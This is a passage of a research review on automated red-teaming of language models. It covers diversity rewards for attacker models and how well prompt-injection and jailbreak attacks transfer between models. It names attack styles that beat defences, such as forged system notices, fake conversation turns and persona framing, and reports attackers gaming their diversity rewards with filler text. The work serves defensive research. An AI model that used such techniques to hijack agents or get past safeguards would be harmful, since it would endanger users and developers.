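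Wang and colleagues report that their attacks became more diverse during training, but they measure diversity with sentence embeddings, which often reflect topic more than technique. Zhang and colleagues illustrate variety qualitatively with plots of embeddings. *MAGIC* (2026) also alternates between training one attacker and one defender, but first trains the attacker on a pool of existing attacks so that it starts with a broader range.

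Outside security, the evidence is mixed. *PopuLoRA* (2026) found that a single model setting its own reasoning problems settles on a narrow range it can reliably solve. When separate models set problems for one another, they diverged and specialised. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program competed against a growing set of earlier ones, and the programs converged towards a single general-purpose behaviour.

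These results may be compatible, because a population has different effects on its own members and on whoever trains against it. Members can specialise if there are several weaknesses to exploit, while an opponent that must face all of them does best with a strategy that works against every member. That is the aim when training a defender, but an attacker that trains against many defenders may likewise learn one universal attack instead of several different ones.

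OpenAI trained GPT-Red as a single attacker against many defenders, and argues that this taught it to probe each model for its particular weaknesses. This is plausible because GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it. An attacker that had to submit without seeing a response would have more reason to rely on a universal attack.

### When one strong attacker may be enough

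If strength is mostly transitive, the case for training against a population is much weaker. The strongest attacker then does best against every defender, PSRO reduces to ordinary self-play, and *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* advises simply looking for the strongest strategy. Wang and colleagues' results fit the transitive case fairly well.

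However, their table contains averages, which can hide differences between tasks. Against the agent after 5 iterations, the newest attacker succeeded 45% of the time and the previous one 41%. If both attackers succeeded on 30% of tasks, the previous attacker alone would succeed on another 11%. A developer who wanted to find as many weaknesses as possible would then need both, even though the newest one looks better against every agent.

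Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter. One attempt per case broke their finished agent in 0.25% of 1,187 cases, or about three. Two attempts by each of four saved attackers, eight in total, broke it in 5%, or about 59. Some of the increase must come from the extra attempts, and the published totals don't show how often the strongest attacker alone could have succeeded with all eight.

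A single language model could also replace a population of adversaries. The adversaries in the robot experiments couldn't represent a wind that might blow strongly from either the north or the south, but a language model can sample very different attacks, such as a forged system notice on one attempt and a fictional story on the next. OpenAI argues that a strong attacker should be capable of such variety, so developers don't need many specialised ones. But training for success tends to remove this variety, as Tava's experiments showed, so the attacker may still end up using only one or two styles.

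Training a population also takes more computing power. The payoff table for PSRO grows with the square of the population, so going from 10 attackers and 10 defenders to 11 of each adds 21 match-ups. In the robot experiments, extra adversaries added no running time because the networks were small enough to process together, but this wouldn't hold for large language models. Even without a population, Liu and colleagues' self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks. GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so training several such attackers could be impractical. *PopuLoRA* reduces the memory required by making each member a small add-on to one shared model, although the members may then share that model's blind spots.

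Researchers could settle this by repeating, with language models, the comparison Vinitsky and colleagues ran on robots, which gave one attacker or several the same total training. They would also need to give both arrangements the same number of attempts against the same defenders, then count the different behaviours and techniques that succeeded.

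## Experiments that reward attackers for diversity

Training against a population of opponents encourages variety only indirectly, while rewarding attackers for variety as well as success does so directly. Attackers trained this way usually score higher on the diversity measure used in the reward, but early ones often did so by rewording a few techniques. Two studies from October and November 2026 reward differences in technique instead, with better results. One also found that defenders trained on the more varied attacks were more robust, though its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

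### Novelty against past attacks

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that helps game-playing programs explore, which is to pay them for reaching situations they haven't seen before. Their attacker's reward for attack x is

R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) − λ ln π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

Here R(y) is a classifier's toxicity score for the target's reply, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the untrained model. The third term rewards unlikely text, and the last two reward novelty. B₁ is the negative of the word overlap (Self-BLEU) between x and all earlier attacks, and B₂ is the negative of the sum of its cosine similarities to them. Each exact copy already in memory lowers B₂ by 1, so the reward for an attack falls each time the attacker reuses it.

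The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model even at the time. Adding the novelty terms made its attacks more varied and drew more toxic replies from two small models trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues couldn't get both improvements by sampling more randomly or by changing the KL penalty.

They also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had produced none on a standard test. But the examples they print look like classifier errors, which an attacker rewarded for diversity will also find. In one, the model politely explains that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier gives the reply an 85% probability of being toxic.

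Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem in two. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own test for success, and the attacker then makes several attempts at each goal. Its reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

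The reward is the product of its factors, so a value near zero for any of them removes most of the reward. If the factors were added, the attacker could collect the reward for success and ignore the rest. The similarity factor applies only to the first attempt and keeps the attacker close to a varied set of examples. The difference factor applies only to later attempts and equals 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In the full version, the researchers first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, leaving mostly style.

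They attacked GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, and trained each attacker three times. These are the average results for jailbreaks:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
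| Several attempts, paid for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, paid for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last two attackers each did best on the measure used in their own reward, although the gap in overall diversity is tiny. Their success rates overstate how well they worked, because they count any reply that a moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply did what the goal specified, the two multi-attempt attackers succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the single-attempt version. The attackers were mostly triggering the filter rather than pursuing their assigned goals.

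### Filling the cells of a grid

Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack of each kind, so a strong attack of one kind can't displace a weaker attack of another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used an evolutionary version called MAP-Elites. Their grid had ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles along the other, and each of the 100 cells held one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

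1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid.
2. Pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's category, then its style.
4. Discard the result if it shares too many words with the prompt it came from.
5. Send it to the target model.
6. Have a judge compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

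The rewriting carries useful ideas from one cell to another. Searches that started from scratch each time, or that only rewrote prompts within their own cell, did worse. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts worked against the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models, and 98% worked against two less robust models.

In a separate test on 100 specific harmful behaviours, the method succeeded on 41. PAIR, an automated attacker that refines its prompts for one behaviour at a time, succeeded on 11 using the same rewriting model. A different classifier put the totals at 7 and 1, so the method still ranked first, but the number of successes depended heavily on the classifier.

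People have to write the list of styles before the search begins, so the search can't add a style that nobody thought of. It also assumes that each prompt belongs in the cell the rewriting model was aiming for. Samvelyan and colleagues didn't use a classifier to check this, partly because classifiers make mistakes. A full grid therefore shows that the model tried every style on the list, though it may not have used them all successfully.

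Successors include *RainbowPlus* (2025) and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory to the search. Tests of defences now use MAP-Elites grids too. For example, the strongest search attack that He and colleagues used against their trained agents evolves its candidates in one.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what the attacker is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest average reward, which a single perfect attack can provide. A GFlowNet tries to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

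π(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. An attack with a reward of 0.30 should appear 1.2 times as often as one with a reward of 0.25, however long training lasts. In the compounding model of selection, the attack with that same advantage took over in about 24 rounds.

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the usual method estimates Z during training and minimises

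(ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x))²

The balance between success and variety has been hard to control. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that a GFlowNet alone lost much of either its diversity or its success, depending on the settings. To fix this, the paper added a second stage that trains a fresh copy of the original attacker to imitate the successful attacks collected during the first. The first stage took almost 42 hours and 78 gigabytes of memory, and the second took two hours and 37 gigabytes.

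Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets still suffer from unstable training and mode collapse, and that the noisy rewards typical of red-teaming make the collapse worse. Their method compares attacks in pairs and subtracts one attack's condition from the other's. This cancels the normalising constant Z, so the attacker no longer has to estimate it. They also had to add a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish. An objective that favours variety therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce varied attacks.

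### Earning the reward without a new technique

The main objection to all of these methods is that an attacker will satisfy a diversity reward in the easiest way it can, at whatever level the reward measures diversity. Examples of this exist at several levels.

RL-Hammer, one of the two published attackers that He and colleagues tested, has optional rewards for low word overlap and for embedding distance. Its developers reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same strategy. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so they also reward brevity. They write that the curiosity attacker's prompts are "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity scores.

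The grid had a similar problem. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the word-overlap filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search put near-copies of a few strong prompts in many cells. They point out that this can help find a weakness that cuts across categories. It also means that nearly identical prompts can fill cells with different labels.

A diversity reward can also stop the attacker from learning to attack at all. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes an added reward for attacks with a low average similarity to a fixed set of reference attacks, which the untrained attacker had written beforehand. The effect was quite different in two settings:

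| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Target during training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 3 |
| Success on goals used in training | Slightly lower | Collapsed |
| Success on new goals | Higher | No gain reported |
| Diversity of successful attacks | Higher than the untrained model's | No gain reported |

Without a diversity reward, the second setting had produced the best attacker, with 85% success on training goals and 29% on new ones, compared with 34% and 21% for the untrained model. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to investigate it. They had weighted success and diversity equally, so a smaller weight on diversity might have worked.

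Their reference set also never changes, so attacks can earn the reward by all moving away from it in the same direction, even if they end up close to one another. The successful attacks in the first setting did become more varied by embedding distance, but the researchers couldn't identify anything new in the attacks they read from the diversity runs.

### Paying for missing strategies

He and colleagues try to solve this by rewarding an attack only to the extent that known strategies don't explain it. In their system, PIPETTE, a small language model lists the strategies in every successful injection and describes each one without mentioning the particular task. Examples include pretending that the user's task is already finished and presenting the planted instruction as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

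Thousands of these descriptions overlap, so the system condenses them into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. It turns the descriptions into embeddings X and looks for a dictionary D and weights Γ that minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first part is small when combinations of dictionary entries reproduce the descriptions well, and the second penalises combinations that need many entries. For each new attack, the system finds the five entries that match best and asks a larger model to rate how fully they explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rating is the explainability score, ES. The coverage reward is

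r = s × (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded version of a known strategy should have an ES near 1 and earn almost nothing.

The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, keeping the old descriptions and adding new ones that the previous dictionary explained poorly. If it never rebuilt the dictionary, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. If it kept only recent attacks, the attacker could cycle back to older strategies that the dictionary no longer contained.

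To compare RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE, He and colleagues built a dictionary from each attacker's successes. They then checked how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a published attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. None of the three attackers had trained on ChatInject.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken, Qwen3-4B | 33% | 69% | 71% |
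| Training tasks broken, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Successful attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Final ES on ChatInject, Qwen3-4B | About 0.20 | Flat or falling | About 0.60 |
| Final ES on ChatInject, Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.35 | Flat or falling | About 0.77 |

PIPETTE therefore broke at least as many tasks as the others while apparently covering more strategies. The ES figures need some caution, though, because PIPETTE's attacker trained on the same kind of score and nobody has checked the rating model against human judgements. ChatInject is also a single family of attacks, so a high score might mean only that PIPETTE had discovered forged conversation formatting.

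PISmith's falling score is also odd, because its collection only grew and its true coverage can't have shrunk. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded rarer ones out of the 32 entries. If so, ES partly measures how balanced a collection is.

### Paying for rare strategies, then for new content

Song and colleagues work on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Their attacker, CoFiBreak, writes a group of conversations for each harmful request and gets a diversity reward only for those that pass a threshold for effectiveness. The main part of this reward depends on strategy. A language model labels each message with the strategies it uses, from a short list. If pₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in one conversation and qₖ is its average share across the effective conversations in the group, the conversation earns

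−Σ pₖ ln qₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The first part rewards strategies that the rest of the group neglects, and the second slightly penalizes mixing many strategies. Suppose fictional framing makes up 90% of a group's labels and an appeal to authority makes up 10%. A conversation that uses only fiction earns 0.11, while one that uses only authority earns 2.30. This resembles giving each technique its own pot of prize money, since a strategy earns less as more of the group adopts it.

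An attacker could still use a single template for each strategy. The second part of the reward therefore compares the content of conversations, after removing the information about the request from their embeddings. A conversation gets a higher reward the further it is from its nearest neighbour in the group and from similar conversations earlier in training.

The most useful comparison is with SEMA, an attacker trained with the same effectiveness reward against the same target, Llama 3.1 8B, but without any reward for diversity. ASR@10 allows ten attempts per request:

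| | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@10 on Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench requests | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| ASR@10 on Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| ASR@10 on GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | 26.9% | 20.0% |
| ASR@10 on GPT-5-mini, HarmBench requests | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Content diversity, AdvBench | 0.174 | 0.363 |
| Time to write one attack | 0.08 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The diversity rewards and strategy labels cost about $24 in API fees per training run and add nothing to the cost of using the attacker afterwards.

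The winning strategies differed by target. Fictional framing was most common against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were most common against the other two. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses against each target. An attacker that had settled on fiction would have given a poor picture of Claude Opus 4.6's weaknesses.

Song and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and retested the attacker on 30 requests. Removing the content reward reduced the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.259 to 0.177, while removing the strategy reward reduced it only to 0.235. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised the distance to 0.321 but lowered first-attempt success from 67% to 41%, so the attacker was earning diversity rewards for attacks that didn't work. Because these tests measured embedding distance, they can't show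 how much of the gain in distinct strategies came from the strategy reward.

### Whether rewards for strategy resist gaming

Rewarding attackers for using different strategies should at least stop the simplest tricks for appearing diverse. Changing letter case or adding filler doesn't change a strategy's description, and a competent labeller should recognise a reworded appeal to authority.

The best evidence that the gains are real is that CoFiBreak's lead held on a list of 397 strategies that its training didn't use. If the attacker had only learned to trigger the labels on its short training list, its lead probably wouldn't have carried over to a different, much longer one. Its success against Claude Opus 4.6 also suggests that at least some of the new strategies are effective. On the first attempt it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 4% for SEMA, so its advantage didn't come only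 from varying its strategies more across ten attempts.

However, both rewards can give credit for a strategy that does nothing, because an attacker can keep a familiar strategy that works and add a rare one. In the example above, a five-message conversation that uses fiction throughout earns 0.11. If it uses fiction in four messages and an appeal to authority in the fifth, it earns 0.39, even if the appeal has no effect on the target. Song and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the attacker can try a neglected strategy without giving up the one that works.

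PIPETTE has a similar gap. It averages the explainability score over all the strategies in an attack, so adding one wholly new strategy to one familiar strategy could raise the coverage reward from 0 to 0.5. Requiring the attack to succeed doesn't prevent this, since the familiar strategy can be what makes it succeed.

Researchers could test whether the rare part of an attack helps it succeed by deleting that part and running the attack again. If the attack still works, it shouldn't count as a success for the rare strategy. Neither study appears to have run this test. If the rare parts don't help, a defender trained on such attacks might learn to resist only the familiar parts.

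### Whether varied attacks train better defenders

Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,200 prompts from 12 of their grids. On 300 prompts from three other grids, attack success fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. The 39% figure is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do, because the 0.3% mostly shows that the model had learned to resist prompts from the same source as those it was retrained on. They didn't train another model on an equally large but less varied set, so the experiment can't show how much the variety helped.

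He and colleagues did compare training sets, and their comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith also covered PIPETTE. They trained two models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, in which the model imitates its own behaviour on clean data. They then tested every version with ChatInject and two search methods that revise an attack up to about 250 times. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most damaging of these three methods succeeded:

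| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in all four rows, though the margins over the next best were small, at three to six tasks. In three of the four rows, the defender trained on PIPETTE's attacks also completed the most ordinary tasks, so these defenders weren't robust simply because they refused to work. The supervised Llama model completed 30% of ordinary tasks after training on PIPETTE's attacks, compared with 15% and 16% for the other two versions, but it had completed 40% before any of this training.

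It's less clear that variety was the cause. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 tasks per training step and the other two worked on four each, so over 250 steps it made about 3,000 visits to the 560 training tasks, while each of the others made about 1,000. That alone could produce a better training set. PIPETTE's attacker also practised on simple known attacks before its main training, and it collected the most successes. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of weak defences.

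A cleaner test would be to train the same attacker on the same tasks with and without the coverage reward, and give each defender the same number of attacks. He et al. tested the components of their defender's training this way, but they don't appear to have tested the attacker's reward. Their complete system cut the success rates of the two search methods to 0–10% on three models, but it also teaches the defender to check its instructions before acting, so that result is even weaker evidence about the effect of variety.

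There is little other evidence. He and colleagues cite earlier jailbreak research, including the two-stage GFlowNet study, as showing that robustness to unfamiliar attacks depends on the variety of training attacks as well as their number. Song and colleagues don't appear to have retrained a defender on CoFiBreak's attacks, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* leaves defensive training to future work.

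PIPETTE attacks the original model once and then trains the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates. Finding those would take a second round, which may be difficult because the attacker would start against a model that blocks nearly everything. The attacker gets the coverage reward only for attacks that work, and He and colleagues expect that a fresh attacker might succeed too rarely to learn from it.

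## Whether winning attacks predict other failures

Developers use winning attacks to train and test new models. The tests are useful only if a model that resists those attacks would also resist others, such as attacks written later or designed for that model. Attacks that beat a robust model seem to predict failures in weaker models fairly well. But resisting a fixed set of old attacks is poor evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

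### Attacks replayed on other models

After the IPI Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks in its benchmark against the 13 contest models and two others, once per model. (Models that couldn't read images got a slightly smaller set.) The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks came from | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
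|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 50% or more | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Only about 67 of the replayed attacks, or 2.5%, worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those had originally targeted Opus, so at most 45 of the 2,635 attacks that targeted other models (1.7%) broke it. A developer who tested Opus only with attacks on other models might have thought it nearly immune, but contestants had broken it on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds.

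Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. But the asymmetry in how attacks transfer between models could also arise if all the attacks exploited the same weakness with different strength. Suppose an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's threshold. An attack that exceeds the highest threshold then works on every model, while most attacks that exceed a low threshold fail on the most robust models.

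The mix of behaviours probably exaggerates the asymmetry too. The attacks that broke Opus cover only behaviours on which someone broke it, and these may be easier on every model. The attacks from weaker models also cover behaviours on which nobody broke Opus. A fairer comparison would use only behaviours on which contestants broke both models, but Dziemian and colleagues don't appear to report one. They warn that contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may inflate transfer. The Opus sample is also small. Even if all 44 attacks were independent, a success rate of 44% would have a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 59%, and attacks by the same person aren't independent.

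The organisers publicly released 95 of this benchmark's attacks, choosing ones that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Because of this selection, any of those closed models would score close to zero on the public set.

### Attacks that work only once

Attacks that won in the contest often failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model. Models' replies vary at random, so some attacks win by luck. If contestants make 1,000 attempts with attacks that work 5% of the time and 50 attempts with attacks that work 90% of the time, about 50 attempts of the first kind and 45 of the second will succeed. Only about 45% of these 95 winning attacks will work on the next try.

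Transfer rates should therefore be compared with the rerun rate on the original model, not with 100%. If Opus's attacks worked on Opus only a little more than half the time, a 44% success rate on another model would mean that they worked almost as well there. Testing each attack once per model also makes the results for individual attacks unreliable. Dziemian and colleagues recommend several runs.

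Ranking techniques by transfer gives a different order from ranking them by success in the contest. Imitated reasoning succeeded most often in the contest but worked in only 27% of replays, compared with about 30% for forged markers, fake conversation turns and ready-made tool calls. The organisers suggest this may be because models expect different formats for their reasoning. These averages mostly reflect attacks that beat weaker models, so the order might differ for attacks that beat strong ones.

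### The 2025 challenge and the government account

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry in the 2025 challenge. Attacks that had beaten more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and those that had worked on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. However, o3 joined the contest late, so contestants could have tried attacks on it that they already knew worked elsewhere. This would make the attacks that beat o3 look unusually transferable.

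The organisers also replayed their benchmark on two models that hadn't been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Across all 19 models tested, one attack per behaviour broke between 20% and 60% of behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour broke nearly all of them on most models. The old attacks therefore predicted failures in new models, at least among models released around the same time.

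CAISI reports that attacks on robust models transferred to weaker ones "but not the other way around". CAISI helped with the IPI Arena analysis and is describing the same data, so its report isn't independent confirmation. The 2025 challenge is better support, though Gray Swan ran both contests and many of the same people may have entered both.

### Why some attacks transfer

Similarity between models seems to explain part of the transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 33 jailbreak strategies, each applied to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of the model's replies for harmfulness and helpfulness.

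They measured similarity using harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, then checked how far two models' lists agreed:

similarity = neighbour links that both models share / neighbour links in either model

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer.

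To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate a second model's answers to harmless requests. This made the models more alike, and jailbreaks made for the first model then worked better on the second. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, but it is stronger evidence than the correlation because the training data included none of the second model's answers to harmful requests.

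*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the paper, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher-based ones. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model.

If this also holds for prompt injection, contests with many targets will favour weaknesses that models share. In the 2025 challenge, a persona that worked on ten models could earn far more than a cipher that worked on one. A developer whose model resisted the winning attacks would then learn something about shared weaknesses but much less about those specific to that model.

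### Replays on newer and better-defended models

Old attacks can still reveal weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject, the email contest, on models that hadn't been in it. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorised tool call:

| Model | Earlier benchmarks | LLMail-Inject attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% on AgentDojo | 58% |
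| GPT-5 mini | Not given | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Under 5% on AgentDojo and SEP | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | At most 0.2% on agent benchmarks | 22.8% |

Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, so its low benchmark scores were a poor guide to its performance on attacks written by people. But the two columns may also differ in how the attacks were selected. The replayed attacks had presumably already triggered the email tool during the contest, whereas benchmark templates can be included without ever having worked.

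These results also complicate the conclusion that attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. Contestants wrote the LLMail-Inject attacks for Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both much weaker than GPT-5, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. One possible reason is that contestants also had to get past separate defences. Another is that the replays counted any correct tool call as a success, while most IPI Arena attacks also had to stay hidden from the user.

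Some of the attacks also worked outside email. When the researchers gave a coding agent the same emails as a data file, 37% of the attacks worked on GPT-4o. They also had a language model rewrite the attacks for other goals, and 28% succeeded in uploading a file and 45% in deleting a calendar event.

In the IPI Arena replays, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this difference exists because some of the attacks were selected for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were selected that way for Gemini 3 Pro. But at most 369 attacks, or nine per behaviour, were selected against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of them had worked on it again, its rate on the remaining attacks would be about 36%, so the newer model probably resisted these attacks better.

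### Robustness or familiarity

A low replay score can mean that a model resists a whole class of attacks, or only that it has learned to recognise the particular attacks being replayed. Suppose 2% of the attacks in an old set succeed against each of two models. New attacks that use the same techniques in different words might succeed 3% of the time against one model and 40% against the other, and the scores on the old set wouldn't reveal that difference.

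Contest organisers create this ambiguity when they give developers the winning attacks to train on. Gemini 3 Pro seems less likely to have been trained directly on the IPI Arena's attacks, since Dziemian and colleagues don't name Google as a collaborator. But Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 challenge, and that contest's attacks may have been similar enough to help.

Removing exact copies from the training data may not be enough to make a test fair. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) studied 15 detectors, small classifiers that screen text before an agent reads it. The training data for one of them, PIGuard, included 1,116 full inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

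PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of attacks using those 53 and 55.8% of attacks using the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for a precise comparison, but training on the attack's wording clearly didn't help much. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The detector that did best on both agent benchmarks was trained on agent-style inputs, and the audit found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks.

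A detector's ranking on one benchmark also barely predicted its ranking on another. The rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Even between two agent benchmarks, it was only 0.28.

Holding out whole sources of attacks gives a more realistic test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin used 18 datasets and compared the usual random split with leaving out one entire dataset at a time. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

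One model's AUC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so its chance of scoring a harmless prompt above an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

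A test of contest attacks could similarly hold out all the attacks from one contest or one team from training. If the trained model resisted the held-out attacks about as well as the ones it trained on, familiarity would be a much less plausible explanation for its resistance. However, Fomin and Liu both studied classifiers, and a model that has learned to follow the right instructions might generalise better than a filter looking for suspicious text.

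### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Someone attacking a particular defence doesn't have to use last year's attacks. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods or human contestants, and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them:

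| Defence | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted data | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Against SecAlign, 2% of the fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 32% of the replayed LLMail-Inject attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. These figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that replaying human attacks is a more demanding test than using a standard template, though still far less demanding than facing a determined attacker. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, human contestants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

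Extra attempts probably account for part of the difference. An adaptive attacker can learn from many failures before succeeding, whereas a replayed attack is normally tried only once. The comparison still matters for security, because real attackers can also try again, but it doesn't show how much better each attack was.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give results for single attempts. They trained a small attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, and then tested it on six models it hadn't trained against. The tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, and the fixed attack was the benchmark's default template:

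| Target | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Models that scored zero on the fixed attack ranged from slightly to severely vulnerable. Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD is the most worrying case because its developers had trained it specifically to resist adaptive injections.

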